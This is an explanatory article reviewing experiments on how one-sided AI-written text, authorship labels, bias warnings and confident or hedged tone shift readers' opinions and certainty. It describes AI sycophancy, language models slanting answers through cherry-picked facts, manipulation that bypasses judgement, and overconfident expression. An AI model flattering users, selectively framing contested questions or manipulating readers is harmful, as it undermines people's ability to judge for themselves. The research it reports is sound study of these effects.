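# How one-sided AI-written text on controversial topics changes people's opinions and confidence

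## What these experiments measure

These experiments test whether AI-written text that favours one side of a contested question changes what readers think and how sure they are of it. Contested questions are questions of policy, value or disputed fact on which informed people disagree. People often read about them in text generated by language models, which are computer programs that have learned to write from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do the summaries above many search results. Researchers in psychology, political science and computer science have run these experiments, many of which follow the same plan. The researchers pay people to take an online survey, ask for their opinion, show them a text or open a chat window, and then ask for their opinion again.

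One-sided text argues for one position and omits or plays down the other. A language model will write it on request. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 100 words persuading a reader to agree with a policy proposal. Whoever runs a chatbot can put the same request in the system prompt, instructions that the user normally does not see. Text can also be slanted without any instruction, because of the text the model was trained on, the web pages it draws on, or sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person asking.

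### Framing and one-sided text

Framing means choosing which considerations to stress, and in what tone, so that one answer looks better supported. Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre on weekdays. One text focuses on cleaner air and faster buses, while another focuses on night-shift workers who have no bus to take. This is emphasis framing, because the texts stress different aspects of the same plan. Equivalence framing states the same fact in different words. For example, "seven in ten households would pay nothing" sounds more favourable than "three in ten households would have to pay".

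The text about air and buses is one-sided if it leaves out the shift workers or barely mentions them. A two-sided text covers the workers as well as the air and buses. The difference is a matter of degree, since a text can mention the workers in one sentence and spend the next four on the buses.

One-sided AI text mostly works by emphasizing some points over others, which is also what most framing research has studied. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten of the frames in earlier experiments on political communication were emphasis frames. The results are hard to interpret because emphasis frames also give readers information. Someone who reads about the buses has learned something about buses, so if that person now supports the charge, part of the change may come from the slant and part from the information. Brugman reports that some communication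 researchers would rather stop using emphasis frames because their effects can't be attributed to framing alone. Others reply that politicians and journalists regularly choose which points to stress, and that experiments should resemble what citizens encounter.

Equivalence frames also convey more than the fact they state. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that one-third do not, hints at their own view. A reader who takes a search summary for a neutral digest might miss such a hint, or might see one in wording that nobody chose on purpose.

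### Opinion, certainty and self-rated knowledge

An experiment can measure several easily confused things about a reader. Stated opinion is how far a person agrees with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100 or 1 to 7. Attitude certainty is how sure the person says they are of that opinion. Self-rated knowledge is how much the person says they know about the topic, which may be much more than they would show on a quiz.

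Gallegos and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, answer "How confident are you in your responses?" on another 0-to-100 scale, and rate their own knowledge on a five-point scale from little or none to expert. They asked about knowledge only before participants read the message, so the study did not measure whether reading it made people feel better informed.

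Each of the three can move while the others stay put. Take some people who read a text in favour of the city's charge:

- One had no settled view. Her agreement rises from 45 to 60, but she still says that she is unsure and knows little about the subject.
- Another already supported the charge at 70 and stays at 70. The text repeats reasons he had heard before, and his certainty climbs from 40 to 75.
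- A third learns how the cameras and exemptions would work. She now rates herself as well informed, with the same opinion as before and the same degree of certainty.

One-sided text can change a reader's opinion, make her more confident in the opinion she already held, or make her rate her knowledge of the topic higher. A researcher who recorded only stated opinion would detect only the first effect. Yet a reader who has become more confident may be harder to persuade with a good counterargument, and one who rates her knowledge higher may feel no need to look for one, even though the text left out the opposing arguments.

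Some studies put position and strength on a single scale. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave participants a slider from complete disagreement to complete agreement and blocked the midpoint of 50, so that everyone had to take a side. A "belief switch" happens when a person crosses the midpoint after reading the AI's response, and a "belief shift" is the distance a person moves toward or away from the AI's position. Someone who goes from 60 to 85 after a supportive response has shifted by 25 points without switching. The slider captures changes that a yes-or-no question would miss, but it does not quite measure certainty. A person who is very sure that a policy is only slightly better than nothing should answer somewhere near 55.

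Researchers use "confidence" for both how sure a reader feels and how sure a text sounds, which is the text's expressed confidence. Wu and colleagues varied expressed confidence by using hedges such as "might" in some AI responses and definite markers such as "clearly" in others. A reader can feel certain after reading a text full of hedges, or doubtful after reading a blunt one.

### Effect sizes and control groups

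Suppose researchers randomly split participants into two groups. The treated group reads a one-sided text in favour of the city's charge, and its average agreement rises from 50 to 58. The control group reads about something unrelated, such as the history of the bicycle, and its average rises from 50 to 52. The effect of the text is the difference between the two increases, 8 − 2 = 6 points.

To compare this effect with one measured on another scale, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD is 25 points, a 6-point effect is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 SD. On a scale from 1 to 7 with an SD of 1.5, an effect of the same size would be 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 points. A weakness of this conversion is that the same 6 points would be only 0.15 SD on a question that splits people sharply, where the SD might be 40 points.

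An average effect of 6 points could mean that every reader moved by 6 points, or that 12 per cent of readers moved by 50 points and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 6 per cent of readers changed their minds.

The control group shows how much answers change for reasons other than the text. In the example, its members moved by 2 points without reading about the charge, so without a control group all 8 points of the treated readers' change would have been attributed to the text. Answering a question once makes people think about it, which may be enough to change their second answer. In a study that lasts days or weeks, the news may also change opinions. If researchers recruit only opponents of the charge, some of them will have given an unusually low first answer, by a slip or in a passing mood, and their second answers will tend to be higher whatever they read. Because people are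 assigned to the groups at random, these influences affect both groups alike, apart from random error, and subtracting the control group's change from the treated group's removes them.

Participants may also answer as they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who is asked the same question before and after reading a one-sided message can guess what the study is about. Some people will give a higher rating to please the researcher, and a few may resist out of irritation. A control group helps less here than with the other problems. People who have just read about bicycles have no reason to think they are expected to support the charge more, so the demand effect occurs only in the treated group, and subtracting the control group's result doesn't remove it. Researchers can disguise the purpose of a study, or ask the question again later in what looks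 like a separate survey, but they can rarely show that no demand effect remains.

The study by Gallegos and colleagues illustrates both difficulties. Across 1,601 participants, agreement rose by an average of 9.74 points between the first answer and the second, and attitude certainty rose by roughly 7 to 8 points. Every participant read a persuasive message, so there is no control group for estimating how much of either rise would have happened anyway. The researchers described the study as a public opinion survey and revealed its purpose only at the end, which should have weakened demand effects. But the second round of questions displayed each person's earlier answer, which could have held people to what they had said before or suggested that the researchers were looking for a change. It is unclear from the data which influence was stronger. These problems have little effect on the study's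 main comparison, between messages with different authorship labels, because all the groups went through the same steps.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with chatbots. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. This nearly matches the previous figure, but it is an effect in the sense of the worked example, while the previous figure is a change over time, and the text may have caused only part of that change.

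### Persuasion and manipulation

Judging whether anyone did something wrong requires looking at how the text changed people's views. Even an accurate measurement of a 6-point shift does not show this. Simon draws the usual distinction that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Many philosophers would also count as manipulation methods that bypass a person's judgement without any false statement, such as playing on fear or guilt.

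*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed attempt to apply this distinction to AI text. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. In both cases the AI's output is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rational persuasion does so with "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation does so "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", in a way likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves. (Heuristics are mental shortcuts, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains.) Unlike many older philosophical definitions, this one doesn't require a manipulator to act intentionally or in secret, which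 makes it easier to apply to a program, whose intentions are hard to establish.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harms from outcome harms. A process harm comes from the way the influence works, and manipulation always involves one because it interferes with a person's judgement. An outcome harm comes from what happens afterwards, and good arguments can lead to one too. For example, someone might use sound reasons to persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. The researchers admit that manipulation and persuasion with good arguments are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation.

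European law draws its own line. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The Commission's original draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed for the wider wording, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, set out four conditions that must all hold:

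1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims at, or results in, a material distortion of behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

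The ban can apply even if no person intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from training that rewards it for responses people like. The ban does not cover "lawful persuasion", which the European Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate in its information and respectful of a person's freedom to choose. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the ban took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement under it.

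Selectively chosen true facts are a hard case for all of these definitions. A chatbot might answer a question about the city's charge with four accurate sentences on air quality and bus times, and not mention the shift workers. A reader can inspect every reason in the answer, but nothing in the text points to the reasons it leaves out.

Each sentence of the answer, taken alone, meets the DeepMind group's description of rational persuasion. But El-Sayed and colleagues also list "cherry-picking" as a mechanism of persuasion, because leaving out relevant information turns attention away from facts that may matter more. They classify it as a change to the environment in which people choose, a category they rank second lowest of six for risk of harm. They reason that all discussion requires some selection, which becomes manipulative when it exploits people's biases to hide or distract from the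 most relevant information. Applying this standard takes considerable judgement, since people disagree about which information is most relevant to a contested question.

Accuracy is not a complete defence under European law either, since the European Commission cites a consumer-law ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision. The chatbot's answer would probably still fall outside Article 5. The guidelines require a substantial effect on decisions rather than a minor influence, and they define significant harm mainly as damage to someone's health or finances. Raising support for a traffic policy by a few points falls well short of that. However, the answer does not fit the Commission's description of lawful persuasion very well, because nobody has told the reader that it was built to favour one side.

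Whether readers know that a text is one-sided probably matters more than the selection of facts itself. A reader who knows that a leaflet comes from a campaign knows to look elsewhere for the other side, but a reader who finds the same sentences in what looks like a neutral summary has no such warning. The messages that Gallegos and colleagues used fall somewhere between the two. The researchers asked GPT-4o for true statistics and a true quotation in support of each proposal, and corrected factual errors by hand. The message in favour of salaries for college athletes cites the revenue of college sport and the market value of an average football player, but omits what salaries might cost other students or smaller sports. Before reading it, participants learned that they would "receive information", and in the next sentence that it came from "a set of opinions about the topic".

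## One-sided policy messages and labels saying who wrote them

Lawmakers who worry about AI-written persuasion have mostly proposed telling readers who wrote a text. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that deploy AI-generated content to label it, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have done something similar, according to *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI. Neither bill passed. These labels don't show whether a text is one-sided, but they could still protect readers if people discount arguments they know a machine wrote. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether people do this.

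### The label experiment

On 1 and 2 July 2024 the researchers recruited 1,725 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant got one of four statements at random. One opposed geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) as too risky to consider, and another opposed importing medicines as a threat to safety controls and the American drug industry. The other two supported paying college athletes salaries and holding social media platforms liable for users' harmful posts.

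Participants first rated their knowledge, agreement and confidence. The researchers then told one group that they had collected opinions from several expert AI models, and each participant picked a model by choosing a number from 1 to 10. A second group picked a human policy expert in the same way, and a third picked a numbered message with no author named. Whatever number they chose, everyone with the same statement read the same message, written by GPT-4o.

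After reading the message, participants rated their agreement and confidence again. They also rated how accurate the information was and how likely they would be to share it. After these ratings, the researchers asked whether a human or an AI had written the message, and whether participants had wondered about this before being asked.

The averages, all on scales from 0 to 100, hardly differ between the groups:

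| | AI label | Human expert label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement | 9.44 | 10.73 | 9.35 |
| Rise in attitude certainty | 7.96 | 8.29 | 6.79 |
| Rated accuracy of the message | 63.49 | 64.75 | 63.86 |
| Likelihood of sharing it | 43.93 | 45.66 | 45.61 |

The labels had no statistically significant effect on any of the four measures. The comparison between the AI label and no label matters most for policy, because most labelling proposals would leave human writing unmarked. After adjusting for topic and first answers, Gallegos and colleagues estimated that difference at 0.11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at −1.73, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the rise. The rise was 1.04 points larger with the human label than with the AI label, but that difference could also be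 due to chance. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points, so they could easily have missed one of 1 or 2.

Most participants accepted the labels, with 94.6 per cent doing so in the AI group and 89.3 per cent in the human group (92.0 per cent across both). The abstract of the first version gave 94.6 per cent for both groups, which the 2026 journal version corrects. But the test of belief was lenient. Gallegos and colleagues counted people as believing the label if they either named the right kind of author or had not questioned the authorship before the researchers brought it up, so someone who skipped over the label could count as believing it. When the researchers dropped everyone who failed this check, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points, just short of conventional significance.

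Age may affect how people respond to the labels. Among participants above the median age, opinions moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human label. This was the only subgroup difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But older participants who saw the AI label did not differ clearly from those who saw no label. Self-rated knowledge had no detectable effect on responses to the labels, although the estimates for the most knowledgeable group are very imprecise.

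The results for attitude certainty follow the same pattern. Readers who knew that an AI had written the message were no less certain afterwards than the others. The overall rise of 7 to 8 points is harder to interpret. People who began unsure gained the most. On average, two participants whose certainty differed by 10 points before reading differed by about 6.6 points afterwards. The message may have given unsure readers something to base an opinion on, but low first answers might have risen without it. The averages also don't show whether people became more certain of a view they took from the message or of one they already held.

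The average rise in agreement, 9.74 points, is probably well above what such a message would produce on most political questions, partly because the study had no control group. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that Americans rarely discuss and that do not divide the parties, because they needed persuasive messages to test whether labels weakened them. This makes the average a poor guide to how much such messages would change opinions on abortion or gun control. The wording of the agreement question may also have raised the average. It repeated each message's opening statement almost word for word, so participants were close to reporting whether they agreed with what they had just read.

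### Why earlier effects were smaller

Gallegos and colleagues took the design of their label experiment from *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Those experiments compared AI messages with human ones and, unlike the label experiment, had control groups. The sociologist Robb Willer worked on both projects.

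In the first experiment, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of banning smoking in public places. Members of the public wrote another 50, competing for a $100 prize for the most persuasive. Each participant read one of these messages, an AI message that another person had picked as the best of five, or a text on an unrelated subject such as the history of skiing. The second experiment did the same for a ban on assault weapons, using the newer GPT-3.5. The third tested only AI messages against a control group, on a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

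Compared with the control groups, the AI messages raised support by 3.62 points for the smoking ban, 1.81 for the weapons ban and 3.15 across the last four policies. The human messages raised it by 3.36 and 2.35 points in the two experiments that included them, which was not statistically different from the AI results. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomized experiments, in which AI and human communicators also did not differ in their influence on attitudes. The messages in the 2022 policy experiments had no labels saying who wrote them, and in the weapons experiment 94.4 per cent of those who read an AI message thought humans had written it.

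Several differences between the studies could explain why these effects are about a third of the 9.74 points in the label experiment. Bai and colleagues subtracted the control group's change, and most of their policies were more familiar and more partisan. They measured support with an average of five questions, some presumably further from the wording of the message than others. They only asked the models to try their best to persuade, while the Stanford team's later prompt required two expert sources of evidence and a quotation.

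Partisanship can't be the whole explanation, because the smoking ban was among the less polarized issues and messages about it still moved people by less than 4 points. The newer model may not explain much either. When Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the smoking prompt a year later, its messages used language much like that of the earlier ones, though nobody tested whether they were equally persuasive. For a single short message on a familiar issue, the evidence supports an effect of 2 to 4 points better than one of nearly 10.

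In an exploratory analysis of their first two experiments, Bai and colleagues also found that the AI messages worked better on people who already leaned toward the policy. Compared with controls, a participant whose support started at 80 moved about 3 points more than one whose support started at 20. There was no such pattern for the human-written messages. If this holds up, one-sided AI text would strengthen existing opinions more than it changes opponents' minds.

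### Labels on one-sided and two-sided articles

Both labels in the Stanford experiment described the author as an expert, which could have offset any distrust of AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*, tested a plainer label and also varied the slant of the text. In mid-2024 they surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses, so their results should reflect the general public better than results from volunteers on Prolific.

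Participants read an article about universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The article was laid out like a BBC News page. One version, headed "UBI: A Brighter Future for All in the UK", described only the benefits. The other described supporters' hopes and then critics' worries that UBI would be very expensive, discourage work and push up prices. For half of the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as its author.

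The label lowered people's confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced their interest in learning more. Support for basic income differed by only 0.02 points, well within the range of chance.

The article's slant mattered much more than the label. Support for basic income was 0.31 points higher among people who read the one-sided version than among those who read the two-sided version, or nearly 8 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The label didn't shrink this gap, which was 0.30 points without it and 0.31 with it. Everyone read one of the two versions, so the gap doesn't show how much either changed opinions compared with reading no article. The versions differed in more than the critics' paragraph, since the one-sided article was also more enthusiastic throughout and mentioned successful trials abroad.

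Readers of the one-sided article were less confident in its accuracy, by 0.10 points, yet supported the policy more. They seem to have noticed a problem with the article without correcting for it, although the averages don't show whether the readers who doubted it were the same ones whose support rose. The label also made readers somewhat more doubtful of the text's accuracy, but that may not be enough to protect them from its slant.

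Even that doubt may fade as people get used to AI. Wang and colleagues had half the participants start with a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. In that group, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 in the other group.

Labels do weaken some kinds of content. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the loss. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, putting a label on a post that had an AI-generated image lowered people's belief in the post's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. The difference between pictures and policy arguments is not very surprising. A photograph persuades partly because it seems to record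 something that happened, and a label removes that impression, whereas a fact used in a policy argument, such as the revenue of college sport, is the same whoever reports it.

Some readers may take an AI label as a sign of neutrality. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments in which Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people arguments against their own position on a policy. Everyone read the same arguments, but people who believed an AI had written them were more open to them than people who believed a person had. Tormala thinks this is because people assume AI has no intention to persuade, no inherent bias and access to a great deal of information. The first two assumptions are wrong when someone has asked GPT-4o to write a persuasive message, and a label that says only who wrote it doesn't correct them.

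### Warnings about bias and persuasion

A warning can address those assumptions directly. The evidence comes from conversations with chatbots, which generally move people further than short messages do. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic question with ChatGPT over three rounds. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the economists' position without making up evidence.

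Before the conversation, one group saw no warning, and another read an even-handed note about possible bias in language models. In the other two groups, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. One of these two groups also read about political donations or remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

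Without a warning, agreement with the disputed view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the basic partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent respectively. The share of people who abandoned their view altogether was 34.4 per cent without a warning and 22.1 per cent with the stronger one. The even-handed note made no measurable difference.

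In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a larger effect from a warning that mentioned no party. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In their second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with a newer model, Grok 4.5. The chatbots argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue".

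The warning reduced opinion change by 1.81 points out of 100 in the first experiment and by 3.23 in the second, where the result just missed statistical significance. A fuller warning in the second experiment, which also included the side the chatbot would take, reduced the change by 3.50 points, so knowing the side added little or nothing.

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent, but this figure is rough. Their pooled reduction of 2.06 points is about a quarter of the average change without a warning, which was 8.42 points. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, and the 8.42 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 16.34. Neither warning study included a group that had no persuasive conversation, so neither could measure how much of the unwarned group's change was due to persuasion. If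 some of that change would have happened anyway, the warnings removed a larger share of the persuasion than the percentages in these studies suggest. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is sound in either case, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

A general warning worked in one study and failed in the other, probably because the wording differed. The warning that failed was fairly reassuring because it described models as designed to give balanced responses and mentioned companies' efforts to reduce bias. The one that worked said that someone might have set the model up to persuade. Orchinik and Rand based it on persuasion knowledge theory, according to which people resist a message once they recognize that its source is trying to influence them. The partisan warnings did not mention any instruction to persuade, but they gave participants another reason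 to see the chatbot as an opponent.

An authorship label does neither of these things. If a chatbot's answer about the city's traffic charge leaves out the night-shift workers, a note that AI wrote it gives the reader no reason to think of them, whereas a note that the answer may stress one side gives her a reason to ask what is missing.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The label experiments used short written texts and the warning experiments used conversations, so the format may account for part of the difference. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. Someone reading a 100-word message can't argue with it, and might make less use of a warning. Warnings may also cause demand effects, since a person who has just read that AI can manipulate people may be reluctant to report changing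 their mind.

A longer lesson can work too, although it is unclear why. *Train Yourself as an LLM (2026)* tested a role-playing exercise of about 15 minutes in which participants go through a language model's training as if they were the model. The exercise made them less susceptible to persuasion by AI and raised their self-reported AI literacy. But neither their literacy scores nor their trust in AI predicted how much the AI persuaded them.

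None of this shows that people judge arguments better after a warning. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was meant to correct what academic economists consider mistakes, and the partisan warnings made it less successful. The warnings had this effect on both Democrats and Republicans, although the two groups read opposite claims about ChatGPT's bias. The researchers told participants at the end that the evidence on such bias was inconclusive. A politician could presumably make a chatbot less persuasive by calling it biased, whether or not the accusation is fair.

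The partisan warnings also made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their own opinions in future (by 0.20 SD for the stronger version) and lowered their general trust in chatbots by 0.10 SD. Orchinik and Rand's warning had no significant effect on trust in generative AI, which is an advantage, but they did not test whether people who had read the warning would also discount a balanced answer.

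## How detail and a confident tone change belief strength

Wu and colleagues separately varied how much evidence an AI reply gave and how sure it sounded, in an experiment whose hypotheses they registered in advance. They recruited 320 American adults through Prolific and kept 304. Each participant rated 24 claims, read an AI reply about each one, and rated the claim again. About 85 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree and 94 per cent reported moderate or higher trust in AI, so the sample was more educated, and probably more trusting of AI, than the public.

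### Six versions of each reply

Participants did two kinds of task. In the fact-checking task, they judged whether a claim was true. The claims came from questions people had asked search engines, and the AI always gave the correct answer, though nobody told participants this. In the opinion task, they agreed or disagreed with statements from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The AI took the participant's side half the time and the opposite side the other half.

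A low-detail reply had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a high-detail reply had at least two of each. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each reply in two more tones without changing its position or facts. The low-confidence version added hedges such as "I'm not sure", and the high-confidence version added phrases such as "Undoubtedly" and "I am confident".

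The medium-confidence version had neither, so "medium" here means a plain statement. "The charge would cut traffic by a tenth" counts as medium, although many readers would find it quite confident. This was also the model's default style, since Wu and colleagues noticed that it left out words like "might" when nobody specified a tone. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) similarly cites one study in which models hedged little and another in which they reported an average confidence of 94 per cent regardless of how good their explanations were.

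### One reader's numbers

To analyse the answers on their slider, which could not rest at 50, Wu and colleagues subtracted 50 from each, so that the sign shows which side a person is on and the distance from zero shows how strongly. They call that distance belief strength. If *a* is 1 when the AI supports the statement and −1 when it opposes it, then:

belief shift = *a* × (rating after − rating before)

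A belief switch occurs when the two ratings have opposite signs.

Suppose a man rates "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" at 30. His recentred rating is −20, so he disagrees with a strength of 20. After reading a reply, he could end up in any of the five categories that the researchers used:

| AI's position on the charge | New rating | Recentred | Switch | Shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
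| For | 62 | 12 | Yes | 32 | Flip |
| For | 42 | −8 | No | 12 | Weakening |
| For | 30 | −20 | No | 0 | Unchanged |
| For | 22 | −28 | No | −8 | Deviation |
| Against | 15 | −35 | No | 15 | Reinforcement |

In the last row, for example, the shift is −1 × (−35 + 20) = 15. The flip has the largest shift, but it leaves the man only 12 points from the middle, so he holds his new view less strongly than he held the old one. The shift from reinforcement is less than half as large, but it leaves him much more committed. So a large shift toward the AI doesn't mean that a person has become more certain.

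Reinforcement was the most common outcome, at 28.7 per cent of trials. Ratings stayed the same in 22.1 per cent, flipped in 21.0 per cent, deviated in 19.3 per cent and weakened in 9.0 per cent.

### Plain statements moved people most

The average shift toward the AI's position was 10.6 points after hedged replies, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after definite ones. In a regression that adjusted for the task and the participant's starting point, plain replies produced 5.84 points more shift than hedged replies, and definite replies 3.42 points more. High detail added 3.72 points. (The model lets detail and tone interact, so strictly the figure for detail applies to hedged replies and the figures for tone apply to replies with little detail. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction.)

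The results were different for changing sides, which meant crossing the middle of the scale. High detail multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4, and a plain tone multiplied them by about 2.1 compared with a hedged tone. Definite replies moved people along the scale but did not produce detectably more switches than hedged replies.

Hedging fairly clearly made replies less persuasive. It is less certain whether "undoubtedly" is worse than a plain statement, because the regressions compare each of these tones only with the hedged one. Their effects on belief shift differ by 2.4 points, about twice the expected standard error, which is only suggestive. Participants noticed little difference. When asked how much the AI had influenced them, on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave averages of 63.1 for plain replies, 61.9 for definite replies and 56.7 for hedged ones.

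Like Wu and colleagues, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that hedging reduces an answer's influence. In their experiment, reported by UC Irvine (2025), 301 people judged how likely AI answers to exam-style questions were to be correct. They trusted an answer least when it began "I am not sure", more with "I am somewhat sure", and most with "I am sure". Only Wu and colleagues compared a plain tone with an emphatic one, and they found that the plain tone did best. The Steyvers experiment had no plain version, since even "somewhat sure" is a mild hedge.

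A study of quiz-takers is harder to reconcile with theirs. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human try to talk people into a right or wrong answer. People complied more with persuaders who used more words such as "completely" and "totally", but persuaders' use of hedges did not predict compliance. These findings are correlational because the researchers counted words in the chats and did not vary them. DeepSeek v3 used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. The two studies also measured different kinds of wording. "Totally" describes how far something is true, whereas "I am confident" describes the speaker, and readers may find boasts about certainty more off-putting than strong claims.

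Readers might also have learned to distrust anyone who sounds too sure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility when they proved wrong. Wu and colleagues gave no feedback on whether the AI was right, so participants could not have learned this distrust during the experiment, but they may already have had it.

Detailed replies may be more convincing partly because they are longer, and not only because people respond to evidence. Replies with more facts and citations are usually longer, and Steyvers's participants had more confidence in longer explanations even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Detail can help readers who are able to check it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people using ChatGPT looked for sources to verify supporting details, and relied less on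 wrong answers when the sources were helpful. Wu and colleagues told participants not to consult anything else, so a second citation could only make a reply look better supported. The number of factual claims also matters in longer conversations with chatbots that argue for a position.

Detail and a confident tone had the most effect on people who started within 25 points of the middle. People with strong views moved less, and the wording of the reply made less difference to them.

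### Why some people moved away from the AI

In nearly a fifth of trials, participants moved away from the AI's position. Much of this apparent backlash was misunderstanding. After each reply, participants had to say which side the AI had taken, and they were wrong in 712 trials (9.8 per cent). They moved away from the AI's actual position in 75 per cent of those trials, compared with 13 per cent of the trials in which they had understood it. Misreadings therefore account for nearly two in five moves away from the AI's position. Many of these people were following the AI's advice as they understood it. When Wu and colleagues reclassified every trial by the side the participant thought the AI had taken, such moves fell from 19.3 to 12.2 per cent of trials.

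Some of the remaining deviations may mean very little, because moving the slider even one point away from the AI's position counts as a deviation. Moves of more than 25 points in that direction were rare.

Hedging seemed to push some people away. Of the 1,407 deviations, 553 followed hedged replies, 429 followed plain ones and 425 followed definite ones. Misreadings were about equally common with all three tones, so they can't explain the difference. More likely, readers who see "I cannot provide a definitive answer" above an argument take it as a reason to doubt the argument. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence also pushed people away, but their counts don't support this. They report a deviation rate of 45.1 per cent for definite replies, while the rate calculated from their counts is about 17.5 per cent, almost the same as for plain replies.

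### Facts and opinions

People moved an average of 15.4 points on questions of fact and 10.9 points on questions of opinion. The share of answers that agreed with the AI rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent in the fact-checking task and from 50.0 to 65.2 per cent in the opinion task. Because fewer people disagreed with the AI on facts to begin with, the net gain equals about 45 per cent of the initial disagreement on facts, compared with 30 per cent on opinions. Belief strength also rose more in the fact-checking task, with answers clustering toward the ends of the scale.

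People may have deferred to the AI more on factual questions because someone could look up the answers, but the tasks also differed in other ways that favoured the AI on facts. Its factual answers were always correct, and participants could earn up to $1.60 extra for accuracy in that task, which gave them a reason to listen. The researchers also excluded ten people who scored below 50 per cent on the fact-checking questions, some of whom may have been the most resistant to the AI's answers.

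The opinion task is the better guide to contested questions. It had no control group, but the AI agreed with participants half the time and disagreed half the time. If people drift toward the middle whenever they answer a question twice, that drift counts as movement toward the AI when it disagreed and away from the AI when it agreed. These effects should roughly cancel out on average, so the 10.9 points are probably mostly an effect of the AI's replies.

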